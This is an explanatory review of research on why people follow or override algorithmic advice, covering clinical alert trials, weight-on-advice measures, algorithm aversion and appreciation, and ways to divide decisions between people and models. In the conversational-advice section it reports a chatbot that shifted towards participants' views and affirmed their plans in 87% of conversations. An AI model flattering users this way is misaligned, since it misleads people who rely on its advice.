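# Why people follow or ignore algorithmic recommendations

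## What it means to act on a model's recommendation, and how it is measured

Doctors, judges, loan officers and managers often see a model's output before they decide. The output may be a forecast, a risk score or a proposed action, and it counts as a recommendation as long as a person still makes the decision. Adherence means doing what the recommendation proposes, and an override means deciding differently after seeing it. People override good recommendations and follow bad ones, and researchers in psychology, medicine and computer science have studied how often this happens, why, and what designers can do about it.

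Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya, added a tool called AI Consult to its electronic medical records. While a clinical officer (a practitioner with a three-year diploma, who often does the work of a family doctor in Kenya) writes up a visit, a large language model checks the notes and returns a green, yellow or red signal, with red marking a critical concern. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomised 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 of the red alerts and rated about 92% of them definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%, and the panel judged 71.6% of these decisions clinically unjustified.

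Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the group with the tool and 2.0% in the group without it. Failures were so rare that the trial could only have detected a large effect, and recovery depends on much besides the consultation, so the similar rates are not enough reason to blame the clinicians. Officers with the tool also wrote better diagnoses and treatment plans, so they used some of its advice.

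### From output to action

Before a recommendation can change anything, a person has to see it, believe it, weigh it against their own view and act on it. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier version of Penda's AI Consult that ran only when the clinician clicked a button. Clinicians used it in about 60% of visits, so in the rest they did not see its advice. An audit also found many cases in which they did not heed correct feedback. Penda then rebuilt the tool to run automatically. A red alert now opens a pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge, while a yellow alert shows a bell that the clinician can ignore.

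Clinicians can see an alert without believing it. Korom and colleagues warn that if the threshold for alerts is too low, clinicians may begin to ignore them. Something similar happened in an American trial of an algorithm that reads electrocardiograms for signs of a weakly pumping heart and emails the doctor to suggest an ultrasound scan. For *Provider Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence–Guided Screening for Low Ejection Fraction*, Barry, Zhu and colleagues (2022) interviewed 29 of the doctors and other staff who received these emails. They rarely opened the full report. One, who had received alerts about patients with known heart disease, said, "After the first couple of doing that, I started almost disregarding." Another doctor immediately doubted that an alert was valid because the patient had end-stage liver failure. This is an example of private information, which is information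 about a case that the decision-maker has and the model lacks.

Even a doctor who agreed with an alert might not act on it, because one that arrived outside a visit meant an extra half-hour phone call. Penda had the same problem when it tested alerts that appeared only as the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory. By then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and felt awkward changing it.

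*Cost-Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Electrocardiograms for Early Detection of Low Ejection Fraction* (Thao, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) reports that the algorithm in the heart trial flagged 692 patients whose doctors received the alert, and 49.6% of them had the scan. It also flagged 664 patients whose doctors did not receive the alert, and 38.1% of them had the scan. The alert therefore changed about one decision in nine, far fewer than the 49.6% adherence rate suggests. Measuring this effect requires a comparison group, which many reports of adherence lack.

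Researchers can sometimes measure how many correct answers are lost at each step between the model and a person's final answer. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in Britain written medical scenarios, and gave most of them a chatbot to consult. Given the full scenario, the chatbots alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. In conversation with a participant they mentioned one in roughly 66% to 73%, partly because people left out symptoms. Participants with a chatbot then named one in fewer than 34.5% of their final answers, which was worse than the control group, who mostly used internet search or their own knowledge. Newer models have since surpassed those in the study (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+). A better model might draw out the missing symptoms, but the larger loss came when participants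 left a relevant condition out of their final answers after the chatbot had mentioned it.

Ignoring a model's advice is not necessarily a mistake. Hospitals use models that warn of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* reports that clinicians evaluated 89% of 31,591 alerts from one such system, TREWS, and confirmed sepsis in 38% of those they evaluated. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that staff at one large health system acknowledged 13% of alerts from another, the Epic Sepsis Model. That model missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and raised many false alarms, so staff had some reason to stop looking at its alerts.

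### Why the question arose

Whether people follow models matters because models often give better advice than the people they advise would produce themselves. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl compared clinical prediction, in which an expert combines the facts of a case by judgement, with statistical prediction, in which a formula combines them. He reviewed 20 studies, on matters such as academic performance and parole violation, and the formulas did better. *Algorithm Aversion*, by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, describes later research. Robyn Dawes found that even simple linear models beat experts at clinical diagnosis and at forecasting graduate students' success. In 2000 William Grove and colleagues pooled 136 studies of health and behaviour and found that algorithms outperformed humans by 10% on average, and did better far more often than they did worse.

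An average over many tasks suggests that habitually choosing the human forecaster leads to less accurate forecasts, though it can't establish whether a given clinician should follow a given tool. Dietvorst and his co-authors named the habit of choosing the human algorithm aversion. Other experiments have found the opposite, algorithm appreciation, in which people give the same advice more weight when they think it came from an algorithm.

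### Measuring movement towards advice

To measure how far advice shifts a judgement, psychologists use a set-up called the judge-advisor system. A participant, the judge, makes a numerical estimate, such as the distance between two cities. The judge then sees an estimate from an advisor, which may be a person, a group or an algorithm, and gives a final estimate. The usual measure is

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate).

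Suppose a person's first estimate is 100, the advice is 140 and the final estimate is 110. The person has moved 10 of the 40 units toward the advice, so the weight of advice is 10/40, or 0.25. The weight is 0 if the person ignores the advice and 1 if they adopt it fully. Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022), in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, pooled 346 results from 17,296 participants and found an average weight of 0.39. The average was 0.32 when the experimenters' description of the advisor suggested poor advice and 0.48 when it suggested good advice. Signs of publication bias suggest that the true overall average is somewhat lower.

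The weight is undefined when the advice equals the first estimate, because the formula's denominator is zero. *Belief Revision and Delusions*, an experiment with schizophrenia patients and a control group, lost 2.33% of its answers this way. A judge who overshoots the advice scores above 1. *Sleep Deprivation and Advice Taking* puts this at about 6% of cases in the literature, and researchers usually cut these values back to 1. A judge who moves away from the advice, from 100 to 90 in the example, scores −0.25. Researchers typically record this as 0, which, as Bailey and colleagues point out, biases the average towards finding that people take advice. Some studies use absolute differences instead, which gives the same move a score of +0.25, as if the judge had moved towards the advice.

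An average can also mislead when every individual value is sound. A mean of 0.3 may describe ten people who each move 30% of the way toward the advice, or seven who ignore it and three who copy it. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* repeats this warning from earlier work by Jack Soll and Richard Larrick. The distinction matters for design because a change that helps people who ignore advice may do nothing for people who copy it.

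### Yes-or-no decisions

For yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to order a scan or grant a loan, researchers count how often people follow or override the advice when it is right and when it is wrong. They use counts because a person can't move partway toward the advice in these decisions.

| | Person follows | Person overrides |
|---|---|---|
| Advice is right | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance |
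| Advice is wrong | Over-reliance | Appropriate reliance |

Adherence counts every case in which a person follows the advice, whether the advice is right or wrong, so it can rise while decisions get no better. If a model is right in 70 of 100 cases and each case has only two possible answers, overriding its advice in the other 30 always gives the right answer.

| | Right advice followed (of 70) | Wrong advice followed (of 30) | Adherence | Correct decisions |
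|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 60 | 10 | 70% | 80 |
| More of all advice followed | 65 | 15 | 80% | 80 |
| Nearly all advice followed | 70 | 25 | 95% | 75 |
| More of the right advice only | 68 | 10 | 78% | 88 |

The second and fourth rows have almost the same adherence but differ by eight correct decisions. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) shows that accuracy can vary even more widely. When a model is right two-thirds of the time and a person follows it two-thirds of the time, final accuracy can be anywhere from 33.3% to 100%.

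The table of four cases counts people as over-reliant even if they would have made the same wrong choice without the advice. Researchers can address this by recording a first decision before showing the advice, as in the judge-advisor system. For example, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, asked participants to predict whether a person earned over $50,000 or whether a defendant would reoffend, showed them advice that was right 70% of the time, and asked again. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) notes that reliance can be inferred only when the first decision and the advice disagree. Of 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, ten judged reliance by the final decision alone and ten also considered the first decision. The other two assessed whether the technology's influence did good or harm.

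### When a departure counts as a bias

Ignoring advice is a bias only against some standard of how much attention the advice deserved. The natural standard is what a person would do who weighed both sources by their accuracy. For numerical estimates, if the errors of judge and advisor are independent and do not lean to one side, the weight that makes the final error smallest is

best weight on advice = (judge's error)² / ((judge's error)² + (advisor's error)²),

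where "error" means the typical size of a miss. Two equally good estimators should meet halfway, which is why Bailey and colleagues treat 0.5 as the rational weight and 0.39 as too low. The halfway rule holds only between equals. If the judge typically misses by 20 and a model by 10, the best weight is 400/500, or 0.8, and the combined estimate misses by about 9. A judge who gives that model a weight of 0.39 misses by about 13, which beats judging alone and loses to copying the model. If the model is the one that misses by 20, the best weight is 0.2, and 0.39 is over-reliance.

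The best weight on the model also depends on how correlated its errors are with the judge's. When the two draw on the same information, they tend to err in the same direction, and the less accurate one adds less. If the judge's typical error is 20, the model's is 10, and the correlation between their errors is 0.5, the best weight on the model is 1.

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) applies the same idea to choices. It defines reliance as the probability that a person goes with the model when the two disagree, and the appropriate level as that of an ideal decision-maker who sees both opinions and the facts of the case. Suppose a person and a model disagree in 40 cases, and the model is right in 30 of them. If the person can't tell which 30, the best policy is to follow the model every time. The four-case table counts the 10 cases where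 the model is wrong as over-reliance, although the person had no better policy available. Suppose instead that the person has private information in 8 of the 40 cases, strong enough to be right in 7 of them. The best policy is then to override the model in those 8 cases and follow it in the other 32, which gives 36 correct decisions. Someone who overrides the model in 8 cases picked at random has the same, appropriate level of reliance but makes only 26 correct decisions on average.

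Guo and colleagues call the loss in that last example discrimination loss, and separate it from the loss that comes from following too often or too rarely. They reanalysed an experiment by Gagan Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered law-school admission questions with a model's help. Participants followed the model more often than the ideal decision-maker would have, but this caused little of their loss, which came mostly from following it on the wrong questions. Guo and colleagues' main estimate of the ideal decision-maker's performance is an upper bound, which inflates discrimination loss, but a more cautious estimate led them to the same conclusion.

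By this benchmark, a person can also accept advice more often than the system is right without relying on it too much. This conflicts with a common rule of thumb, and *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) lists an acceptance rate higher than the system's accuracy among the signs of excessive reliance. Suppose a model is right 70 times in 100 and a person cannot tell its good advice from its bad. Accepting everything gives 70 correct decisions, while accepting a random 70% gives 58.

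### Trust and adherence

Many studies measure how far people say they trust a system, which is easier than observing what they do with it. But trust is an attitude, and it doesn't always match adherence, which is behaviour. Raees and Papangelis describe one person who trusts a system highly because it agrees with them, and another who distrusts a system but has to rely on it. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024), scores on a scale that included questions about trust correlated at 0.22 with over-reliance and at 0.26 with accuracy, which account for about 5% and 7% of the variation between people.

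The heart-scan interviews support the same conclusion. Barry and colleagues interviewed members of the five care teams that had followed the alerts most and the five that had followed them least, and the interviewers did not know which teams were which. The two groups described the tool in much the same terms. At Penda, every clinician who had the tool and answered Korom and colleagues' survey said it had improved the care they gave.

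Counts of followed and ignored alerts also leave out the errors that clinicians learn to avoid before an alert appears. During that study, the share of visits that began with a red alert fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians who had the tool, which suggests that they had learned to do this.

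## Whether people prefer advice from people or from algorithms

Some experiments find that people prefer human advice to an algorithm's (algorithm aversion), and others find the reverse (algorithm appreciation). Much of this conflict comes from differences in what participants knew about the algorithm and what they could choose instead of it.

### Seeing an algorithm make mistakes

Dietvorst and colleagues ran five studies with 2,367 participants. In three of them, participants read facts from a real business student's application, such as test scores and essay quality, and forecast how the student had ranked against classmates on grades, reputation and career success. In the other two, they ranked American states by number of departing airline passengers. A statistical model used the same facts to predict the same rankings.

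In four of the studies, the researchers randomly divided participants into four groups. One group made 10 or 15 practice forecasts and learned the true answer after each. Another saw the model's forecasts and the true answers. A third made forecasts and also saw the model's, along with the true answers, and a control group skipped the practice. Everyone then chose whether their bonus would depend on the model's forecasts or their own (in one study, another participant's). Those who chose the model could not change its forecasts.

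The model did better than people in every study. Human errors were 15–29% larger on the student task and 90–97% larger on the airline task. In the first study, participants would have earned $1.78 on average with the model's forecasts and $1.38 with their own. But people who had seen the model's forecasts were less likely to bet on it than people who had not. Across all five studies, of the 741 participants who saw both sets of results, 610 (83%) saw the model do better. These people also chose it less often than people who had not seen it perform, although in the smaller airline study that difference could have been due to chance.

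In the first study by Dietvorst and colleagues, confidence in the model, on a scale from 1 to 5, averaged 3.04 in the control group and 2.49 among those who had seen only the model's results. Participants' confidence in their own forecasts averaged 2.70 in the control group and 2.47 among those who had seen only their own results, a difference that could be due to chance. Seeing the model's errors lowered confidence in it in all four studies, while seeing the human's errors lowered confidence in the human in only one. Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people lose confidence faster in an algorithm than in a person who makes the same mistake. No participant saw identical mistakes from both, but the human's mistakes were larger, which should have lowered confidence in the human more.

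Part of the drop in confidence in the model was a reasonable correction. In the larger airline study, the control group expected the model to place about 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it got only 6 right. People who had watched it expected about 15. Expectations of the human forecaster also halved, from about 17 to 8, and the true figure was 2. People still expected the model to do better than the human, yet only their confidence in the model fell significantly. Among participants who thought the model more likely than themselves to be exactly right, 63% of those who had not seen it perform bet on it, compared with 55% of those who had.

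### The same advice under two labels

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, used the judge-advisor system to study people who had no record of the algorithm's performance. Everyone in an experiment got the same number as advice, but some were told it came from people and others that it came from a simple algorithm. Both descriptions were true, because the number was an average of many earlier participants' estimates.

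| Task | Participants | Weight on advice "from people" | Weight on advice "from an algorithm" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A man's weight, from a photograph | 202 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| A song's position in next week's chart | 215 | 0.21 | 0.37 |
| How much someone would like a possible date | 286 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| The photograph again, with students | 102 | 0.35 | 0.50 |

Another 52 students chose which adviser to hear from, and 39 of them (75%) picked the algorithm. Logg and colleagues also showed 119 researchers the materials from the dating experiment, and the researchers wrongly predicted, on average, that people would give more weight to advice labeled as coming from a person.

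People can show algorithm appreciation, giving an algorithm's advice more weight than a person's, and still rely on the algorithm too little. In another experiment, 671 people learned that their advice came either from one random past participant or from an algorithm that drew on 314 of them. They gave the person's advice a weight of 0.24 and the algorithm's a weight of 0.34. The best weight is 0.5 for a single stranger of equal skill and almost 1 for an average of 314 independent, unbiased estimates. Participants therefore under-relied on the algorithm by more than they under-relied on the person.

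The preference for the algorithm disappeared among experts. Logg and colleagues gave 70 American national security professionals and 301 members of the public the same four tasks, which included forecasts about Brexit and cyber sanctions. The public again gave the algorithm more weight. The professionals gave little weight to advice from either people or algorithms, so they were reluctant to take advice in general rather than averse to algorithms in particular. When the advice carried the algorithm label, their forecasts were less accurate than the public's. The accuracy result rests on only three forecasts, and the professionals, 67 of whom were men, differed from the public in more than expertise.

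The preference for algorithms also weakened when people could use their own estimates instead. Logg and colleagues reused the airline task without showing participants past results. When the alternative was another participant's estimate, 88% tied their pay to the algorithm, compared with 66% when the alternative was their own. Both groups had the same confidence in the algorithm, but people trusted their own estimates more than another participant's.

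Dietvorst and colleagues had already seen signs of this. Their participants bet on the model more often when the alternative was another person's forecasts than when it was their own. In a study that varied the pay rule, an easier target made participants more confident in their own forecasts and less likely to choose the model, but did not change their confidence in the model.

### How both findings can be true

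The two sets of experiments agree where they overlap. In the control groups of Dietvorst and colleagues, where nobody had seen any forecasts, people either preferred the model or were indifferent. The aversion appeared after people saw errors, and Logg and colleagues never showed their participants any. Logg and colleagues point out that other researchers often cite the earlier paper as proof of a general distrust of algorithms, which Dietvorst and colleagues did not claim to have found.

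The measures also differ in that the weight on advice compares an algorithm with a human adviser, while the forced choice in most of the aversion studies compared it with the person's own judgment. Suppose a person first estimates 100 and the advice is 140. They move to 118 if the advice comes from an algorithm, a weight of 0.45, and to 112 if it comes from people, a weight of 0.30. That is algorithm appreciation, even though the person stays closer to their own number in both cases. If forced to choose between 100 and 140, the same person might well keep 100, and a researcher would record a rejection of the algorithm.

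In the later airline experiment, 66% of participants chose the algorithm over themselves, so an all-or-nothing choice doesn't produce aversion by itself. They chose before they had seen any facts about the state or made an estimate, so they had no number of their own to defend. A doctor who gets alerts every day is more like the people who avoided the model, because the doctor already has a view of the patient, has seen the tool give false alarms, and must either act on the alert or not. Someone who consults a forecast of an event years away is more like the people who favoured the algorithm, because they can't yet know whether the forecast was right.

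### Pooled evidence

Reviews that pool many experiments usually report Cohen's d, which is the difference between the average response to the AI and the average response to the human, divided by the spread of responses between people. In the reviews below, a positive d favours the AI and a negative d favours the human.

Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025), in *Not all AI is created equal*, pooled 440 results from 76,142 people and found an average d of −0.21, meaning people responded less favourably to AI than to humans. At that average, a randomly chosen person's response to the human is more favourable than another person's response to the AI about 56% of the time. The effect varies so much that in a new study it could plausibly lie anywhere from −1.20 (strong aversion to AI) to 0.78 (strong appreciation), according to the team's results tables, *Descriptive Statistics*.

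Some of this variation corresponds to differences in how the experiments were set up. In the same tables, the average was −0.27 when the human alternative was an expert and 0.01 when it was an ordinary person. People also responded to accuracy, though they still leaned towards the human when the AI was equally accurate. The average was −0.53 when the AI performed worse than the human, −0.23 when they performed equally well, and −0.11, which is not reliably different from zero, when the AI performed better.

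Aversion has also shrunk. The average effect was −0.42 in studies published from 2015 to 2019 and −0.12 in later ones. The newest studies date from 2023, so they can't settle how people respond to today's chatbots. Zehnle and colleagues also conclude that effects shrink as studies become more realistic, but the separate comparisons in their tables support this only weakly. Studies with real money at stake averaged −0.16 and the others −0.22, a difference that could be due to chance. The 21 results from field settings averaged −0.25, no closer to zero than the rest.

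Qin and colleagues (2025) propose in *AI aversion or appreciation?* that people favour AI when they think it more capable than a human at the task and see no need for personal treatment. They tested this rule on 442 results from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. People favoured AI when both conditions held (d = 0.27) and humans when either failed (d = −0.50). MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025) gives fraud detection as a task that meets both conditions, and therapy, job interviews and medical diagnosis as tasks where people want someone to recognise their circumstances. The rule comes from comparing different tasks, and tasks that call for personal treatment may also differ in other ways, such as how much is at stake.

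A third review, *Automated Versus Human Agents* (Gelbrich, Roschk and colleagues, 2025), pooled 943 results on how customers respond to robots, chatbots and algorithms. It reports correlations, where 0 means no difference between machine and human. For algorithms, the correlation was −0.15 for people's opinions of the agent and −0.25 for their intentions towards it, but only −0.03 for their behaviour, such as choosing it. The behavioural estimate draws on 48 results and is imprecise enough to be consistent with a small effect in either direction. It also comes largely from different experiments than the opinion estimate. Subject to those limits, the review suggests that surveys overstate how often people will refuse an algorithm's advice.

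### The belief that one's own case is different

In experiments reported in *Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence*, Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2019) found that people were less likely to use a health service, and would pay less for it, when the provider was a machine. They traced this to "uniqueness neglect", the worry that an AI provider will fail to account for a patient's particular characteristics and circumstances.

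Longoni and colleagues tested this explanation in later experiments and found more resistance among people who saw themselves as more unusual. The worry no longer had an effect when the researchers described the AI's care as personalised, when the patient was someone else, or when the AI only supported a doctor who made the decision. Many clinical tools only support a doctor's decision, so patients may object to them less than the other experiments suggest.

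The result for other patients is a reason to doubt that the worry rests on a considered view of what models can do, because a model that suits other people's cases will suit most people's own. Sometimes a person does have private information, like the doctor who knew of a patient's liver failure. But people can worry about uniqueness neglect without such information, simply because they have a general sense of being different.

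Longoni and colleagues concluded from three of their experiments that people resisted medical AI even when it was better than the human. *Patients prefer artificial intelligence to a human provider* (Pezzo and Beckstead, 2020) reaches the opposite conclusion from the same data. Participants had rated their preference from 1 to 7, where anything above 4 favoured the second provider. In all six cases where the second provider was a machine more accurate than the human, the average rating was between 4.64 and 5.97, so on average people preferred the machine.

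The original experiments do show a smaller effect. People preferred the second provider even more strongly when it was a human with the same advantage in accuracy. Being a machine made a provider less appealing, but accuracy had an effect two to three times as large by the usual measure. Seven of the ten original experiments could not have shown this because both providers were equally accurate or participants had too little information to compare them.

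### Doubt about accuracy and plain dislike

People who choose a human over an equally accurate machine may doubt that the machine is as good as they have heard, or they may simply dislike taking advice from it. Antoniou (2025), in *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, set out an economic model that separates the two. An evaluator judges a piece of work that comes from either a human or an algorithm. The evaluator starts with a belief about how good each source is on average, and then looks at the work, which gives an imperfect signal of its quality. They combine belief and signal, giving more weight to whichever is more precise. They approve the work if its estimated quality exceeds a personal cost, which represents their distaste for that source. The resulting bias against the algorithm is

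aversion = [P / (P + S)] × (believed human ability − believed algorithm ability) + (distaste for algorithms − distaste for humans),

where P is the precision of the evaluator's prior view of the work's quality and S is the precision of the signal.

Suppose an evaluator believes humans are 10 points better than algorithms, and dislikes algorithms by an extra 2 points. If the evaluator then sees a signal of quality that is as precise as the prior belief, the belief gets half the weight, and aversion is 0.5 × 10 + 2, or 7 points. If the signal is nine times as precise, the belief gets a tenth of the weight, and aversion is 0.1 × 10 + 2, or 3 points. As quality becomes perfectly visible, aversion falls to 2 points. The part of aversion that shrinks as quality becomes easier to see therefore comes from beliefs, and the part that remains comes from dislike.

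Antoniou asked 349 people in Britain to judge whether five answers to economics questions were correct, and paid them £0.50 for each right verdict. Some participants got questions with clear mathematical answers, and others got questions that called for judgement, where quality is harder to see. Antoniou told some participants that the answers came from economists, others that they came from chatbots, and the rest nothing about the source. The answers were the same in all three cases.

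Participants approved human and chatbot answers at similar rates on both kinds of question, so they showed no aversion whose source the test could identify. Each group had fewer than 70 people, too few to rule out a small bias. Under the model, the similar rates could also arise if people dislike chatbots but think they are more able than economists, and the two effects cancel out.

Other results suggest that people do dislike algorithms to some extent. In the experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues, most participants who were equally confident in the model and the human bet on the human. Participants who had seen the model perform also bet on it less, and their lower confidence in it did not fully explain the difference, although the five-point scale may have been too crude to capture the whole drop in confidence. In the tables from Zehnle and colleagues, people have judged AI to be about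 as competent as humans since 2020 (0.02), but their emotional (−0.17) and behavioural (−0.19) responses to it have stayed negative. This is consistent with people coming to accept that algorithms are accurate but still disliking them, though the three figures come from different sets of results.

The distinction between doubting a model's accuracy and disliking the model matters to anyone who wants good advice followed. Evidence that a model is accurate can correct a mistaken belief, but it gives people no reason to stop disliking the model. Dislike is also not always an error. A patient who knows that a human doctor is slightly less accurate, and still wants one, is making a choice about their own care. But when a doctor ignores a good recommendation out of dislike, the patient suffers the consequences.

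### Advice from a chatbot in conversation

Most of these experiments gave advice as a single number or verdict, but many people now get advice by talking with a chatbot. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) entered participants in a lottery for £97 and asked how much of the prize they would give to a malaria charity if they won. Before deciding, some discussed the question in a live text chat with ChatGPT-5.5, some discussed it with another participant, and some had no discussion. The experiment had 572 participants, including those who acted as advisers.

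People rated the chatbot as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, by a large gap of about 0.9 to 1 standard deviations. But they did not donate more after talking with it. The average donation was £25.80 after talking with the chatbot, £28.30 after talking with a person and £30.40 with no advice, and these differences could be due to chance. Only 64% of those who chatted with a person believed it was a person, but the donation results were the same among those who did. The evidence that advice made no difference is weakest when comparing the chatbot with no advice, so the chatbot may have lowered donations slightly.

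Maier and colleagues suggest that one reason the two kinds of adviser had similar effects is that, when they proposed an amount, their proposals were similar, averaging £36.70 for the chatbot and £35.90 for humans. When asked directly for a decision, the chatbot gave the full £97 to charity in all 20 attempts, but when talking with a participant it moved towards that person's view. It affirmed what the participant planned to do in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers. Participants tended to rate advisers who agreed with them as less manipulative, which may partly explain the chatbot's high ratings.

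Neither group gave more than people without advice. The similarity of the proposals doesn't explain this, since they were higher than the average donation in every group. Participants probably gave the proposals little weight, because the preference they stated before the chat strongly predicted what they finally gave. This was not under-reliance, because there is no correct amount to give to charity. When a question does have a correct answer, people instead risk accepting the mistakes of a chatbot that they rate highly and that tends to agree with them.

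## How people combine a model's output with their own judgement

To combine a model's recommendation with their own judgement well, people need to know why the two differ. A shop manager may expect higher sales than a model does because a festival is coming to town and the model has no data on festivals, in which case the manager should raise the forecast. But if the manager expects higher sales because they misread last year's figures, they should accept the model's forecast.

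### One weight for every case

Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2025), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, propose that people tend not to make this distinction. Instead they follow a rule that the researchers call naive advice weighting:

final prediction = w × model's prediction + (1 − w) × own prediction.

Here w is the weight on advice. The rule is naive because w stays the same in every case, whether or not the person has valuable private information.

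Suppose a manager predicts sales of 130 for each of two products and a model predicts 100 for each. The manager averages the two predictions and gets 115 for each product. A festival will raise sales of the first product but not the second.

| | Model | Manager | True sales | Final prediction (w = 0.5) | Weight that would be right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First product, with private information | 100 | 130 | 120 | 115 | 1/3 |
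| Second product, without it | 100 | 130 | 100 | 115 | 1 |

The final prediction for the first product is 5 too low, because the manager moved too far towards the model. For the second it is 15 too high, because the manager did not move far enough. So the manager, using the same rule both times, over-relies on the model for the first product and under-relies on it for the second.

Choosing a better constant weight doesn't solve the problem, because any weight between 1/3 and 1 leaves the two predictions wrong by 10 on average. To get both right, the manager has to start from the model's 100 and add the 20 sales that the festival will bring. This leaves out the other 10 in the manager's first prediction of 130, which came from misjudging facts the model had already used.

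The earlier formula bases the best weight on how accurate the person and the model are on average, so it is a good guide only when people can't tell which cases they know more about. A manager whose average weight looks right may still give the model too much or too little weight on every product.

Balakrishnan and colleagues tested their idea in an online experiment where participants predicted demand for 20 products and could see an algorithm's predictions. Participants tended to follow the naive rule, which raised their prediction error by 20% to 61%.

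### Telling people what the model already uses

In a second experiment, Balakrishnan and colleagues told participants which inputs the algorithm used, which they call feature transparency. This cut prediction error by 25%, even though participants did not learn how the algorithm combined those inputs. A manager who knows that a model already accounts for price and season can work out that only the festival justifies a different forecast. In a third experiment, they steered participants away from averaging and towards using only their private information to decide how far to depart from the algorithm, which cut error by 34%.

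Feature transparency helped because participants became better at judging how to depart from the algorithm, rather than just being pushed towards it in every case. For the two products above, someone using it well would give the model less weight for the first and more for the second. In a real shop, though, a list of inputs can mislead. A model with no festival data may still have learned that sales rise in the same week each year, and a manager who adds the festival's effect would then count it twice.

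The third experiment builds on *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* (2021). In that paper, Ibrahim, Kim and Tong compared asking a company's staff for a complete forecast with asking them only how much the forecast should change because of information they have and the algorithm lacks. They showed mathematically that asking for the adjustment leads to more accurate predictions, because people who make a complete forecast have to process all the public data again and add random errors in doing so.

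Asking for an adjustment has no advantage when the forecaster is perfectly consistent. The advantage grows with the random error people make when using public data and shrinks with the random error they make when using their private information. Experiments with students and online workers supported these predictions.

A company can also have an algorithm, instead of the person, make the final combination. *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection*, in the journal *Management Science*, describes one such method, by Flicker (2025). It takes a manager's forecast, corrects it for bias and calculates how much stock to order. The method outperformed both the managers' own orders and purely algorithmic ones across eight experiments, some of which gave managers private information as images or sounds.

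### When copying the model would do better

Researchers studying whether people use a model well usually can't see what private information those people have. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, use a measure that avoids this problem. It applies to yes-or-no questions, such as whether a statement is true, when the model gives calibrated probabilities. Calibrated probabilities match how often the answer is yes, so 70% of the statements given a probability of 0.7 are true.

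V(x) is the share of statements that people classify correctly after seeing the model's probability x that a statement is true. Someone who copied the model would call a statement true when x is above 0.5 and false when it is below. They would be right with probability max{x, 1−x}, the larger of x and 1−x. Copying the model therefore gives 90% accuracy at x = 0.9 or x = 0.1, and 50% at x = 0.5.

People add something to the model if V(x) is above max{x, 1−x}, the result they would get by copying it. If V(x) is lower, they are giving the model too little weight, whatever else they know. Someone who weighed their own evidence correctly would depart from the model only when that evidence was strong enough, and so would do at least as well on average as by copying it. People can also beat the model without making the best use of it.

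In July 2024, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky asked 1,501 Americans to each check 30 statements from a database based on Wikipedia. About 65% of the statements were true. Participants saw a calibrated probability from GPT-4o, which had no internet access, and they could search the web. They earned 35 cents for each correct answer, plus a chance at $20 that rose with their accuracy.

Participants were right 73.5% of the time, about the same as if they had always copied GPT-4o (73.3%). But they did worse than copying when the probability was below 0.33 or above 0.69, and better when it was in between. When it was 0.5, they were right 62% of the time.

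### Five ways to divide the work

Once researchers know V(x), they can predict how well people and a model will do under arrangements that nobody has tried. The model should decide alone in cases where copying its output does better than V(x), and a person should decide where V(x) is higher.

V(x), how often people are right after seeing probability x, can also help decide how much of a model's prediction to show them. Participants who saw a probability of 0.24 were right about 73% of the time, and those who saw 0.81 were right about 79% of the time. If half of a set of statements had the first probability and half the second, people who saw the exact figures would be right on 76% of them, while people who saw only the average, about 0.53, would be right on roughly 63%. But a vaguer prediction could lead to better decisions if a near-certain one made people stop checking for themselves, and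 the researchers cite an earlier experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua that found this.

These predictions assume that a person's accuracy depends only on the probability they see, not on how the designer chose what to show. To test this, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky recruited 2,000 new participants in September 2024. Each person checked eight statements under each of five policies.

| Who decides | What people see | Predicted accuracy | Actual accuracy |
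|---|---|---|---|
| The model below 0.33 and above 0.69, people in between | The exact probability | 75.1% | 74.9% |
| The model below about 0.4 and above 0.68, people in between | Only that 57% of their statements are true | 74.8% | 74.7% |
| People decide everything | One of three probabilities ("stoplight") | 73.2% | 72.5% |
| People decide everything | The exact probability | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| People decide everything | Only that 65% of all statements are true | 67.3% | 68.9% |

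When people made every decision, seeing the model's probability raised their accuracy by about 3.5 points. Letting the model decide the clear cases added another 2.6 points. On the uncertain cases left to people, seeing the model's probability added only 0.2 points, which could be due to chance. Almost all of the gain came from dividing the statements between people and the model rather than having them work on the same statement.

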